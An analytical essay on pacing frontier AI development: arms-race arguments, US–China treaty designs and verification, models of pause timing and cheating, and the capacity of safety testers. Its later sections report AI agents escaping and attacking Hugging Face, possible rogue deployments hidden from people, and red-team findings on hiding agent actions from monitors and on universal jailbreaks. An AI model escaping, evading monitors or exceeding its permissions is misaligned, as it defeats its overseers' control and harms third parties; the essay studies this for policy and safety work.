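
President Trump cites China as his reason for rejecting a slowdown and has said that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to TechRadar's *Pacing the Frontier*. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, puts the American lead at six to nine months and says every month counts. The security specialist John Strand compares the situation to the nuclear arms race and thinks one side will slow down only if it believes the other will too.

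80,000 Hours points out that Sacks also pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's sales abroad, which seems inconsistent with treating every month of lead as important. That inconsistency would not make the argument wrong, but some hawks have made claims that weaken it. The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* attributes China's steady lag of a few months to repeated distillation of American models. If that is right, slower American releases would also slow Chinese progress.

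Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would make them comfortable with pacing, and nobody had a clear answer. If they always want a larger lead, the United States can never slow down. But wanting a margin is reasonable when the ratio of US to Chinese compute might be five or 16. A delay of two or three months would leave the United States ahead on most of these estimates, while a year would leave it ahead only on the most favourable ones.

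The Chinese government has not offered to slow down in return. In September it dismissed the American calls as coming from a "Cold War playbook". Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. He was responding to an essay in which Amodei called a Chinese lead a grave danger and wanted democracies to keep their own lead as large as possible. That month Beijing also warned of countermeasures if Washington tried to constrain Chinese models, according to Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*. Beijing had little reason to welcome a slowdown on Amodei's terms, and its response doesn't show what it would do if the United States slowed down without them.

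## Could an international agreement hold?

If China slowed down at the same time, American companies could hold back for longer than their lead lasts. But neither government would trust the other's word, so each would need to detect cheating early enough to respond. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, the political chances of an agreement can depend on how well states can verify each other's compliance.

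### What inspectors would need to know

Inspectors would have to find out where the AI chips are, what they are being used for, and whether anyone has hidden some. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways to check. A country can use some of them on its own, but others require either the rival's consent to inspections or an agreement about the hardware.

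Counting chips is the verification method closest to ready. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. Chips that report their own location would need fewer visits, but someone has to build that function into them.

Finding out what the chips are doing is harder, because no company wants to show a rival country its code and model weights. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose fitting every data cable that leaves a cluster with a device that records a hash, a short fingerprint that reveals nothing useful about the data but changes if anyone alters them. An auditor could later demand the original data for a particular moment and check them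 in a closed facility. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a similar design that checks random samples to keep costs down.

The tools for verifying claims about AI are unfinished. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya reports that their developers have mostly agreed on a first version but have yet to publish the details. Amodo, a group building such tools, asks governments and companies in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* to say which claims they most want to check. One such claim is that the model a company uses for its own research is the one that passed its safety tests.

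Hidden chips are the hardest problem. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total compute, which implies a total of about 2 million. The AI Futures Project thinks the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The remaining 1.5% of China's total would be 30,000 H100 equivalents, but the high and low estimates for smuggled chips alone differ by about 1.3 million, more than 40 times as many.

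That comparison is somewhat unfair, because Epoch AI has to work from court cases and press reports, while inspectors would have sales records and access to buildings. They could count a smuggled chip in a declared data centre as easily as any other. Still, in *Additional research for Plan A*, the AI Futures Project itself admits to "substantial uncertainty" about secret projects.

### Two designs

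Four MIRI researchers, including Barnett, drafted a complete treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The AI Futures Project published its alternative, Plan A, in July 2026. The project's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a scenario in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The team calls it a recommendation, not a prediction.

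| | MIRI treaty | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | No training run above 10^24 FLOP; approval and monitoring from 10^22 | A ceiling on capability, which both countries raise together |
| Research | Ban on work that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating easier | Companies publish their training methods and model designs |
| Inspection | Chip tracking, monitored data centres, inspections of suspicious sites, interviews | Nearly all chips in licensed data centres that the rival may audit |
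| Duration | Until superintelligence is safe to build, potentially decades | Agreement in 2029; pause at the level of top human experts from 2035 to 2040, or longer if needed |
| If a country cheats | Sanctions, export controls, disruption of the project | Destruction of data centres built since the agreement |

The MIRI limits are very strict. A single machine with eight H100s, running at half its theoretical speed, would reach the lower threshold in about a month. Training DeepSeek's R1 took about four times as much compute as the upper threshold allows. Companies could keep using their existing models, but could not train another with that much compute. The 30,000 untraced chips in the earlier example could exceed the upper threshold in less than a day.

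Barnett had earlier doubted that compute caps alone would slow algorithmic progress much, which helps explain the ban on research. If methods kept improving threefold a year, then after about 18 months a developer could match a model that took 5 × 10^24 FLOP while staying within the limit. Members could change the thresholds, and an executive council of the United States and China would run the agreement. Scher and colleagues concede that the treaty would give up the American lead and might expose sensitive information. They think it would work technically if governments adopted it today, but they don't think the political will exists.

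Plan A lets AI keep improving. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of its text, says the two governments would first take joint control of sales by the few companies that design and make AI chips. They would then move existing chips into licensed sites and fit monitoring equipment, which he thinks needs one or two more years of development. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the plan, puts the initial hardware cost in the single-digit billions of dollars, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The equipment might add 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre.

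Both countries would keep buying chips during the agreement, so if it collapsed, the race would resume at a faster pace than before. Kokotajlo proposes making the new chips easy to destroy. Each country would hold kill switches for the other's new data centres, or the data centres would be built on neutral ground, with American sites in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Either country could then destroy its rival's data centres without attacking the rival's homeland.

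The designs differ most on how long restraint can last. Alexander thinks an agreement meant to last for decades will probably collapse before then. Russia and the United States kept nuclear arms limits for a long time, but Russia suspended the last treaty in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Alexander also expects that better chips and methods will eventually let a university-sized laboratory train a dangerous model, and that inspectors could not then find every such laboratory. Consumer chips could also become a loophole. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says that if their production were on course to double, Plan A might require tradable limits or chips redesigned so that they cannot train AI.

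MIRI's team would slow this process by banning the research behind it. That ban would be much harder to enforce than a limit on large training runs, because many useful discoveries need only a handful of chips. Plan A avoids some of the problem by aiming to end its pause within about a decade. That depends on researchers solving alignment in that time, and Kokotajlo would let the pause continue if they failed.

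In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman points out that, by Plan A's own technical assessment, many essential systems do not exist yet. He also argues that monitoring can reveal a violation but cannot give a government a reason to stay in the agreement as technology and leaders change. Plan A's team puts the chance of something like the plan happening at 5–20%.

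### Why cheating gets easier during a pause

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines when staying in an agreement stops being worthwhile. It adds a second country, six months behind the leader, to the takeoff model from Gan's work on racing companies. In the model, if the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to close the six-month gap, because it has less to learn from the leader as the gap narrows.

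If both countries pause and the follower secretly resumes development on the first day, it reaches the leader's frozen level after 12 months. But compute doubles every six months during the pause, so the follower needs only 8.6 months if it waits a year before cheating, and 5.7 if it waits two. The leader has the same amount of time to discover the cheating and restart its own programme. Discovering the cheating ten months after it began would be early enough if it began at the start of the pause, but too late if it began a year in.

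Each country must expect to lose by cheating, and it must gain more from the agreement than it pays for monitoring. Both conditions hold if

ln[(T − R) / (C − R)] / w ≤ (C − R) / η

C is what a country gets if both sides comply, T is what it gets if it cheats successfully, and R is what it gets if both race. The window w is the number of months in which the other side must find the cheating, and η is the cost of monitoring. The left side is the lowest monthly detection rate that deters cheating, and the right side is the highest rate a country will pay for. If the countries differ, the higher of the two left sides must not exceed the lower of the two right sides.

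Gan sets C at 2.5, T at 3.2, R at 1 and η at 27. With these values, the countries will pay for a detection rate of at most about 0.056 a month. That rate deters cheating only while the window is at least 6.9 months long.

| Months into the pause | Window (months) | Detection rate needed per month | Value of complying, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
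| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1, so after 18.9 months the countries would do better without the agreement. If they kept monitoring at its starting level, the chance of catching a cheat in time would fall from 32% to 17% over two years. The expected value of cheating would rise from 2.5 to about 2.8, while complying would still be worth 2.5 before monitoring costs.

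In the model, a 32% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating, but any attempt would still have about a two in three chance of succeeding, which few governments would find reassuring. Even on the first day, cutting that chance to 10% would take more than three times as much monitoring as the countries are willing to pay for.

Halving the cost of monitoring would let the agreement last up to 31.8 months, while doubling it would rule out any agreement. If both countries did verified safety research at the leader's level, complying would be safer and the agreement could last up to 25.5 months. If the leader needed two months to restart, the maximum would fall to 10.9 months.

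The agreement is also more fragile when the countries are more alike. A follower six months behind the leader, with as much compute and relying only on its own research, could catch up in 4.4 months, which is too quick for an agreement to hold at these costs. This is a problem for Plan A, which deliberately lets other companies and countries catch up with the frontier. Its five-year pause is also more than three times as long as Gan's limit. But Gan assumes that a cheating country can use every chip it has bought since the pause began. If Plan A's kill switches worked, the cheater would lose those chips and the window would shrink much less.

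Gan says no evidence guides the choice of some payoffs, so the 18.9-month figure is only illustrative. The model also treats overtaking the frozen leader as decisive, but in Gan's simulation a leader that waits the full 36 months before restarting still finishes takeoff first. The finding that the window shrinks is firmer, as long as compute keeps growing and the cheater can use it.

### Inspectors in the laboratory

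In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) of the Center for AI Safety think countries could start monitoring without new technology. They propose placing American inspectors inside Chinese frontier AI companies and Chinese inspectors inside American ones. Inspectors could read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but not change anything. Most AI companies already record much of this, including employees' screens and keystrokes. To find hidden clusters, inspectors would compare chipmakers' sales records with the chips in declared data centres, then check satellite images and electricity use.

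Companies would object that this gives away their secrets. Choussat and Khoja reply that a determined state can steal most of them anyway, by hacking or through employees.

The physicist Steven Koonin, a former US energy official, takes nearly the opposite view. In his Hoover Institution paper *Regulating AI Development* (2026), he calls a comprehensive treaty futile for three reasons. Inspectors have nothing distinctive to look for, since AI training resembles other computing and anyone can copy a model in seconds. States abandon agreements when compliance becomes expensive, as many did with climate targets. AI has so many benefits, from cancer diagnosis to farming, that voters would not let a government restrain it for long.

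The main factual disagreement is about how visible frontier AI is. Koonin writes that someone could train a 70-billion-parameter model on a rented cluster and pass it off as weather forecasting. That might fool an outside observer, but a model of that size is not at the frontier, and Epoch AI already tracks the largest sites from outside. Koonin is right that a satellite cannot show what the chips are doing, which is why Choussat and Khoja want people on site.

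Koonin's objection becomes stronger as better methods let developers train the same model on fewer chips. Both treaty designs would restrict research to slow this progress, so how long inspectors can rely on finding large clusters depends partly on whether those restrictions succeed.

Whether governments would accept inspectors and keep their promises is largely a matter of judgement. Koonin expects democracies to comply and authoritarian states to cheat, especially as AI becomes militarily decisive. Choussat and Khoja expect each country to want the other restrained, because mass unemployment, AI-assisted terrorism and escaped AI agents would threaten both.

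In Gan's model, the outcome can depend on differences like these, which are too small for anyone to measure. If successful cheating were worth just over 3.9 instead of 3.2, as Koonin might argue, no agreement could start. If complying were worth 2.8 instead of 2.5, as Choussat and Khoja might argue, the agreement would last until the planned restart was too close for cheating to succeed.

Koonin's point about lost benefits counts more against the MIRI treaty than against Plan A, which predicts extremely fast economic growth even under the agreement. He would support narrower bans, for example on AI designed to develop biological weapons or attack nuclear command systems. These would be easier to defend to voters but would barely change when large training runs happen. In another Hoover paper, his colleague Niall Ferguson argues for a US–China détente based on AI arms control.

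### The talks between Washington and Beijing

So far the US and Chinese governments have agreed to talk. On 25 September 2026, after President Trump met Xi Jinping, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. China's statement the following day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

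An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, though it does not limit anyone's training runs. If escaped AI agents from one country broke into companies in the other, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, officials could quickly explain that the break-in was an accident. Relations over chips have worsened. In November Washington restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent advanced chips abroad, which makes any agreement on shared control of chips seem further off.

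Britain has called for a wider compact among the G20. Scher and colleagues think companies elsewhere could undermine a purely bilateral deal within a couple of years, and wider membership would help with this. The G20 includes South Korea, where two of the three main makers of advanced memory are based, and the European Union, where ASML builds its machines. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips, is not a member.

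Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. Choussat and Khoja imagine an American slowdown followed by an offer of mutual inspections. Either plan would let the United States begin without waiting for a treaty, but American companies would be losing their lead until China responded.

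## Does extra time make AI safer?

When American companies give up part of their lead, or two governments agree to pause, they gain time. That time makes models safer only if somebody uses it to work out why models misbehave, build institutions or settle what the public will accept. Meanwhile, people go without any benefits better AI would have brought, and existing models stay in use.

### What people would do with the time

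Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, set out the basic case for delay in a March 2026 essay that gives his own views, not the company's. He argues that safety research takes time, and that developers who don't have enough of it between generations of models will sooner or later build one they cannot control. AI models can do much of the research, which helps because human researchers are few and slow, but the result still depends on how long the models have. Carlsmith thinks opponents of delay often avoid this point. He writes that if they admit humanity might need a slowdown to survive and still rule one out, "our plan is to die" in the case where it is needed.

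Governments also need time to hire inspectors and write rules. That can take years, so a six-month pause may not help them much. Society also has to decide how to use the technology, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) counts more time for that debate as a benefit of pacing. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof expects the period when jobs begin to disappear to be especially useful. Voters can see the problem by then, and governments can still prepare for worse.

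Extra time doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it to make AI safer. Congress has not passed a frontier AI safety law in the more than three and a half years since the 2023 open letter called for new regulators and audited safety protocols.

### When is a month worth most?

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody had a good answer for what to do with the time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models cheat and attack other companies' computers, so researchers have real cases to examine. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

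The argument for delaying a pause until better models exist applies to research, but officials could have started setting up regulators and writing safety protocols in 2023 without a misbehaving model to study. The argument also gives no basis for deciding when to stop waiting. Next year's models will be more revealing than today's, so by the same reasoning a pause should wait for them.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, would pause once developers have artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term he deliberately leaves loose, but before they deploy it widely. He expects a "safety windfall" then, because researchers can examine the real system and use its help. In his scenarios, safety work before AGI removes 5% or 10% of the remaining risk each year. Afterwards it removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for the next twelve. Risk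 falls by almost half in those 16 months, which would have taken between six and thirteen years at the earlier rates. On average, a month of work with the finished system therefore reduces risk as much as five to ten months of earlier work. Bostrom chose the rates for illustration, and no one has measured them.

Some research may take many years whatever models are available. If each idea has to fail before someone thinks of the next, ten researchers can't do ten years of one researcher's work in a single year. People who believe this put a high value on early years. But bad theories usually fail because of new evidence, much of which has to come from advanced models. Any delay that moves the final date back a month also gives a long project an extra month, whether the delay comes in 2027 or just before that date. The need to do research in sequence is therefore a reason not to dismiss early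 delay, but not a reason to prefer it to later delay.

### Two kinds of danger

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, puts these considerations into a model of a single developer. It covers the same 18-month takeoff as Gan's work on racing companies, with the same 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. Capability F rises from 0, when AI can fully automate coding, to 1, when it outperforms top human experts at almost everything. The danger in any month is

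hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

The first term, h(F), is the state hazard, the danger of having a model of that capability in the world for a month. The second is the step hazard, the danger of moving up to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. The step hazard depends on how far capability rises. A developer that moves at half speed faces half as much step hazard each month for twice as many months, so the total step hazard stays the same, while the total state hazard doubles.

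S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves both hazards, for the current model and all later ones. The monthly hazards add up to a total H, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so an H of 1.386 gives a 75% chance.

Suppose the developer pauses for 12 months at the start, its compute doesn't grow, and its safety research continues at the usual rate. In Gan's scenario, a month of that research removes 8.3% of all later hazard, so a year of it cuts later hazard from 1.386 to 0.493. The pause itself adds only 0.018, because the first model is not very dangerous. The total hazard is then 0.511, which corresponds to a 40% chance of catastrophe.

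If research were half as productive, the same pause would leave a 57% chance, and if it were twice as productive, 17%. If the research produced no new knowledge, the pause would only add a year of exposure to the first model, and the chance would rise to almost 76%.

Gan got the 8.3% by working backwards from a judgement, not from a measurement. The AI Futures Project judged that good regulation could cut a 75% risk to about 40%, and Gan treated that regulation as a 12-month pause. The model can therefore show how much depends on the rate of learning, but not whether extra time makes AI safer.

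That rate matters even more for rules that slow development without stopping it. If safety research achieved nothing, reserving minimum shares of compute for customers and safety would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. A rule that allowed only older models in AI research would raise it by 16.8 points, because most of the extra time would come late, when the models are most dangerous. Gan also tried ten sets of assumptions about safety research. Minimum shares lowered the risk in all of them, by 15 to 71 points. The effect of the older-models rule ranged from a 36-point fall to a 12-point rise.

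### Early or late in a takeoff

In this model, the value of a short pause is the knowledge gained per month multiplied by the hazard still ahead, minus the hazard of the current AI system. A month's pause at the start of the takeoff reduces the total hazard of 1.386 by 0.117. The value then falls, and from month 15.9 a pause does more harm than good, because the existing AI system is dangerous by then and little of the takeoff remains for new knowledge to make safer.

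Better models might make safety research more productive, and early findings might not apply to later models. Gan tests both possibilities with a 12-month pause, during which the developer moves its capability researchers' compute to safety work. After the pause, the developer returns to its original pace of development.

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at month 0 | Risk if it starts at the best month |
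|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting helps noticeably only when both possibilities hold, and then it improves the result by just three points. Whether early knowledge keeps its value makes a difference of about 15 points. For someone planning safety research, finding methods that will still work on later models therefore seems more important than picking the best month for a pause.

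Bostrom prefers a late pause largely because he assumes that AI cannot cause a catastrophe until someone launches it. Researchers can then study the finished system safely during the pause, while the world's usual risks continue. Gan counts the system as dangerous during the pause too. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July suggests that developers cannot take containment for granted.

The two positions are also closer than they look, because Gan's month 0 is itself a late stage that developers have not yet reached. Neither model supports a pause at the level AI had reached in 2023.

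### Compute overhang

Compute overhang is compute that accumulates during a pause and allows faster progress once the pause ends. In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months and research capacity grows with the square root of compute, so research capacity doubles every year. If capacity starts at 1, it is 2^(t/12) after t months, and the total work done over those t months is proportional to 2^(t/12) − 1.

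The takeoff requires 2^1.5 − 1, or 1.83, units of work. By month 12 the developer has done 1 unit and has 0.83 left, which would take six more months at full speed. If it first pauses for six months, it resumes at month 18 with a capacity of 2.83, up from 2 at month 12. It finishes when 2^(t/12) reaches 2.83 + 0.83 = 3.66, at month 22.4. The remaining work takes 4.4 months instead of six, so the six-month pause delays the end of the takeoff by only 4.4 months.

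This agrees with Gan's general formula for a pause of δ months that begins at month z:

e^(γt) = e^(γt₀) + e^(γz) × (e^(γδ) − 1)

t₀ is the original date of a milestone, t is the new date, and γ is the growth rate of research capacity, which is 0.0578 a month. With t₀ = 18, z = 12 and δ = 6, t is 22.4. This result doesn't change if better AI systems speed up AI research, because in this model the speedup depends on the systems' capability rather than the date.

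The next table shows the formula's results for six-month pauses that begin at different times. The last column gives the time from reaching half of the final capability to the end, a period that contains three-quarters of the danger.

| Pause begins | End of takeoff delayed by | Time spent in the upper half of capability |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | – | 2.9 months |
| Month 0 | 2.4 months | 2.5 months |
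| Month 6 | 3.3 months | 2.4 months |
| Month 12 | 4.4 months | 2.2 months |
| Month 17 | 5.7 months | 8.6 months |

According to felipecalerof, developers should spend as long as possible in the "critical window", when models are advanced enough to study but not yet dangerous. He objects to the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter because a pause that ends before this window would make it shorter. He recommends gradual limits on research compute that last through the window and that governments can tighten or loosen. These limits would also reduce some of the overhang along the way. If the overhang keeps growing, reaching the forbidden level gets cheaper, and more companies and countries can afford to break the rule.

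Katja Grace's complaint that people count a temporary delay as no delay applies here, since the pause at month 12 still delays the end by more than two-thirds of the pause's length, despite the overhang. A developer can also use the extra compute for something other than capability research. Its compute doubles over the six months, so capability research then needs only a quarter of it, instead of half, to follow the original schedule six months late. If a rule limited capability research to that quarter, the end would move by the full six months, and the developer could use the rest of its compute for safety research or customers.

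It is less clear that the faster finish is more dangerous. In Gan's model, it makes the takeoff slightly safer because the developer spends less time with each dangerous model. If the developer pauses for 12 months at the start and learns nothing, the model adds 0.028 of hazard during the pause and removes 0.201 afterwards, which lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points. By the same method, the six-month pause at month 12 lowers it by about one point. A 12-month pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the risk.

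These results assume that doubling the speed exactly doubles the step hazard per month. If it more than doubles the hazard, for instance because nobody has time to test a model before the next one arrives, the overhang could make a pause harmful. Bostrom adds that a long pause would leave the world with less practice in living with weaker AI.

### People who die while waiting

About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that superintelligence might cure. Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal condition. He counts only people alive today and assumes that they have 40 years left on average. If the launch goes well, he assumes they would die at the rate of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries and so live about 1,400 more years on average. If it fails, everyone dies. Launching at once would then give them a longer life expectancy than never launching, as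 long as the chance of failure is below 97%. If success added only 20 years of life, that threshold would be 33%.

A short delay can still be better than an immediate launch. The best one is

t = (1/r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the risk today, r the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these results, among others:

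| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Risk today 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The table favours delay more than its author's reputation for wanting speed would suggest. At a 50% risk, the best option is to wait for years unless safety research makes almost no progress. People who are old, ill or poor should want an earlier launch than these averages suggest, because they have less to lose and less time to wait.

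Bostrom also overstates how many people would die during a short delay. His model converts forty years of remaining life into a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, but 170,000 deaths a day add up to only about 0.75% of the world's population a year, because so many people are young. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, using 0.75% raises the best delay from eight months to about eleven years. The right answer is somewhat less than eleven years, since the people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age.

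Carlsmith uses the 0.75% figure alongside a 0.1% yearly chance of some other existential catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic. Even if safe superintelligence eliminated both dangers, another year of delay would be worthwhile as long as it lowered the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks safety research could easily achieve that reduction each year for years, though maybe not for decades.

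He also objects to leaving out future generations, a simplification Bostrom acknowledges. Damon Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) asks what is best for humanity as a whole. On that view, people should launch AGI once another year of safety work would improve humanity's chances by no more than that year's other existential risks would reduce them. If those other risks are 0.1% a year, as Carlsmith assumes, and the risk from AGI starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the wait is about 29 years, when the risk from AGI is just under 1%. If the other risks were 1% a year, the wait would be about eight years.

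The same progress in safety can justify a delay of months or of decades, depending on whether future people count and how dangerous the world is without superintelligence. Assuming three decades of steady progress is optimistic. Advanced AI could also make engineered pandemics more likely during the delay, a possibility Carlsmith regards as his biggest doubt.

In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as mostly an argument for rushing and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58, older than most of the people Bostrom averages over, and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any policy.

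### Less careful developers

A pause may let developers who take fewer precautions get ahead, or push the work into secret and military projects. For this reason, Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to pause while it is ahead. Such a pause needs no new authority, but it can last only until competitors catch up.

Carlsmith, citing Grace's earlier work on arms races, replies that rivals do not always gain by rushing. In his example, humanity has a 50% chance of extinction if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. You have good reason to rush if your rival is rushing, but if your rival is holding back, rushing raises the chance of extinction by 40 percentage points, and a better position if humanity survives may not be worth that risk.

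With these numbers, each country wants to do whatever the other does. If one assumes the other will cheat, it may start the race that both wanted to avoid. The example works only if both governments take the danger seriously. A government that thinks the risk is 1% will rush whatever the other does, and showing it a model of incentives won't change its mind.

### A pause spent too early

If governments pause AI development before AI is visibly dangerous and nothing happens, people may conclude that the pause was pointless and refuse another one when they need it. Bostrom lists this among more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire. Others include safety rules that add paperwork without making AI safer, and a temporary ban that becomes permanent.

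His calculations even support speeding up in scenarios where AGI is five years away and the risk today is 20%. The best plan is then to reach AGI as fast as possible, pause for about 16 months and launch, 3.7 years before the world would otherwise have reached AGI. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The plan depends on the safety windfall, and on developers stopping when a launch would bring them the greatest rewards. If they sped up now and then failed to stop, they would have given up the years before AGI and gained nothing in return.

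Carlsmith would rather "build the brakes" first, so that governments and companies can slow down if the evidence gets worse. He prefers limits that apply at every new level of capability, with a realistic way for developers to meet the standard and move on. He thinks it is misleading to imagine one long pause that solves the problem. With repeated limits, nobody has to guess the best month to pause, and a restriction that comes too early can be short.

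He also warns against keeping a restriction until someone has proved that AI is safe or nearly every expert agrees. Other existential risks continue during the delay, so at some point another year of waiting does more harm than good. To recognise that point, officials need testing to estimate how much danger remains and how fast it is falling.

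## What does investment in testing and safeguards buy?

Anyone who wants to know how much danger remains depends on a small number of testers. METR, the non-profit that measured the pace of research at Anthropic, had about 35 employees earlier in 2026, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August. The four largest cloud companies spent that much on capital projects about every 45 minutes during the third quarter. But METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said the group was short of talent, not money, even though it advertised salaries of up to $503,000.

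In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute reported a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has about $10 million, according to ChinaTalk.

The companies have more people to draw on. Anthropic is moving 100 or more employees to safety and security work. That is about three times METR's whole staff, but only about 2% of Anthropic's, if Mowshowitz's percentages are right.

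Testers also often have little time. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers only days with its newest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. The American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in 2024, covering biology, hacking, software development and safeguards. Their technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) came out four weeks after customers got the model. In September 2026, METR published a summary of its tests of Claude Opus 5.5 on the day Anthropic released the model.

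Testers can work for longer when they aren't waiting for a release. METR's study of research at Anthropic, for example, took 11 weeks. Much of the most useful recent work has been done this way.

### What the tests have changed

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, two researchers, one each from the non-profits METR and Redwood Research, tried to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. They found several new weaknesses, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor. Another might have let OpenAI's coding agents get round their security limits and act with their users' full permissions.

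OpenAI received a 61-page report and says it has patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards. METR and Redwood have not checked the patches. OpenAI was also expanding the monitoring system during the exercise, so it might have found some of the flaws anyway.

Still, two people needed only three weeks to find them. Even at METR's top advertised salary, their pay for that time would have been less than $60,000, although OpenAI's staff also had to spend time helping.

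Through testing, Anthropic learned of a weakness in its monitors while its models were still unlikely to be able to exploit it. A METR researcher spent three weeks attacking the monitors and managed to disable or fool them with modest effort. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. The most advanced models have to reason in ordinary language to do hard tasks, and a monitor can read that reasoning, so METR thinks current models would find it very hard to copy the attack.

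Testers have also measured how much harder it has become to break safeguards against misuse. The UK institute's staff look for universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get past a model's safeguards on a wide range of harmful requests. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute compared two models released six months apart. Its experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier model and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, in the later one.

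Seven hours is a serious obstacle for an amateur but not for a determined group with expert help. The institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. One person can find a jailbreak and share it with thousands of others, so the time needed to find one matters less if the company is slow to notice and block it. These measurements are also of little use for judging models that anyone can download, because users can remove many of the safeguards.

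Some test results have delayed a release. For example, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests. An outside group could not have made that decision.

Other warnings came in time but did not prevent an incident. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It thought the agents could not yet hide a large rogue deployment from an active investigation, but expected more robust deployments to become much more plausible within months.

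METR published this in May, about two months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. It had described the general danger but had not predicted that attack.

### Tests that wear out

A test is useful for tracking progress only while models fail part of it. Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, in July 2025. About 14 months later, models could solve nearly every problem in that tier, so it could no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one.

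METR's original task suite has a similar problem, since it cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In a 2026 job advertisement, METR called the suite close to saturation and said it expected to run a successor on models over the next 6 to 18 months. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published results from new METR tests, which are part of the replacement, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They warn that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

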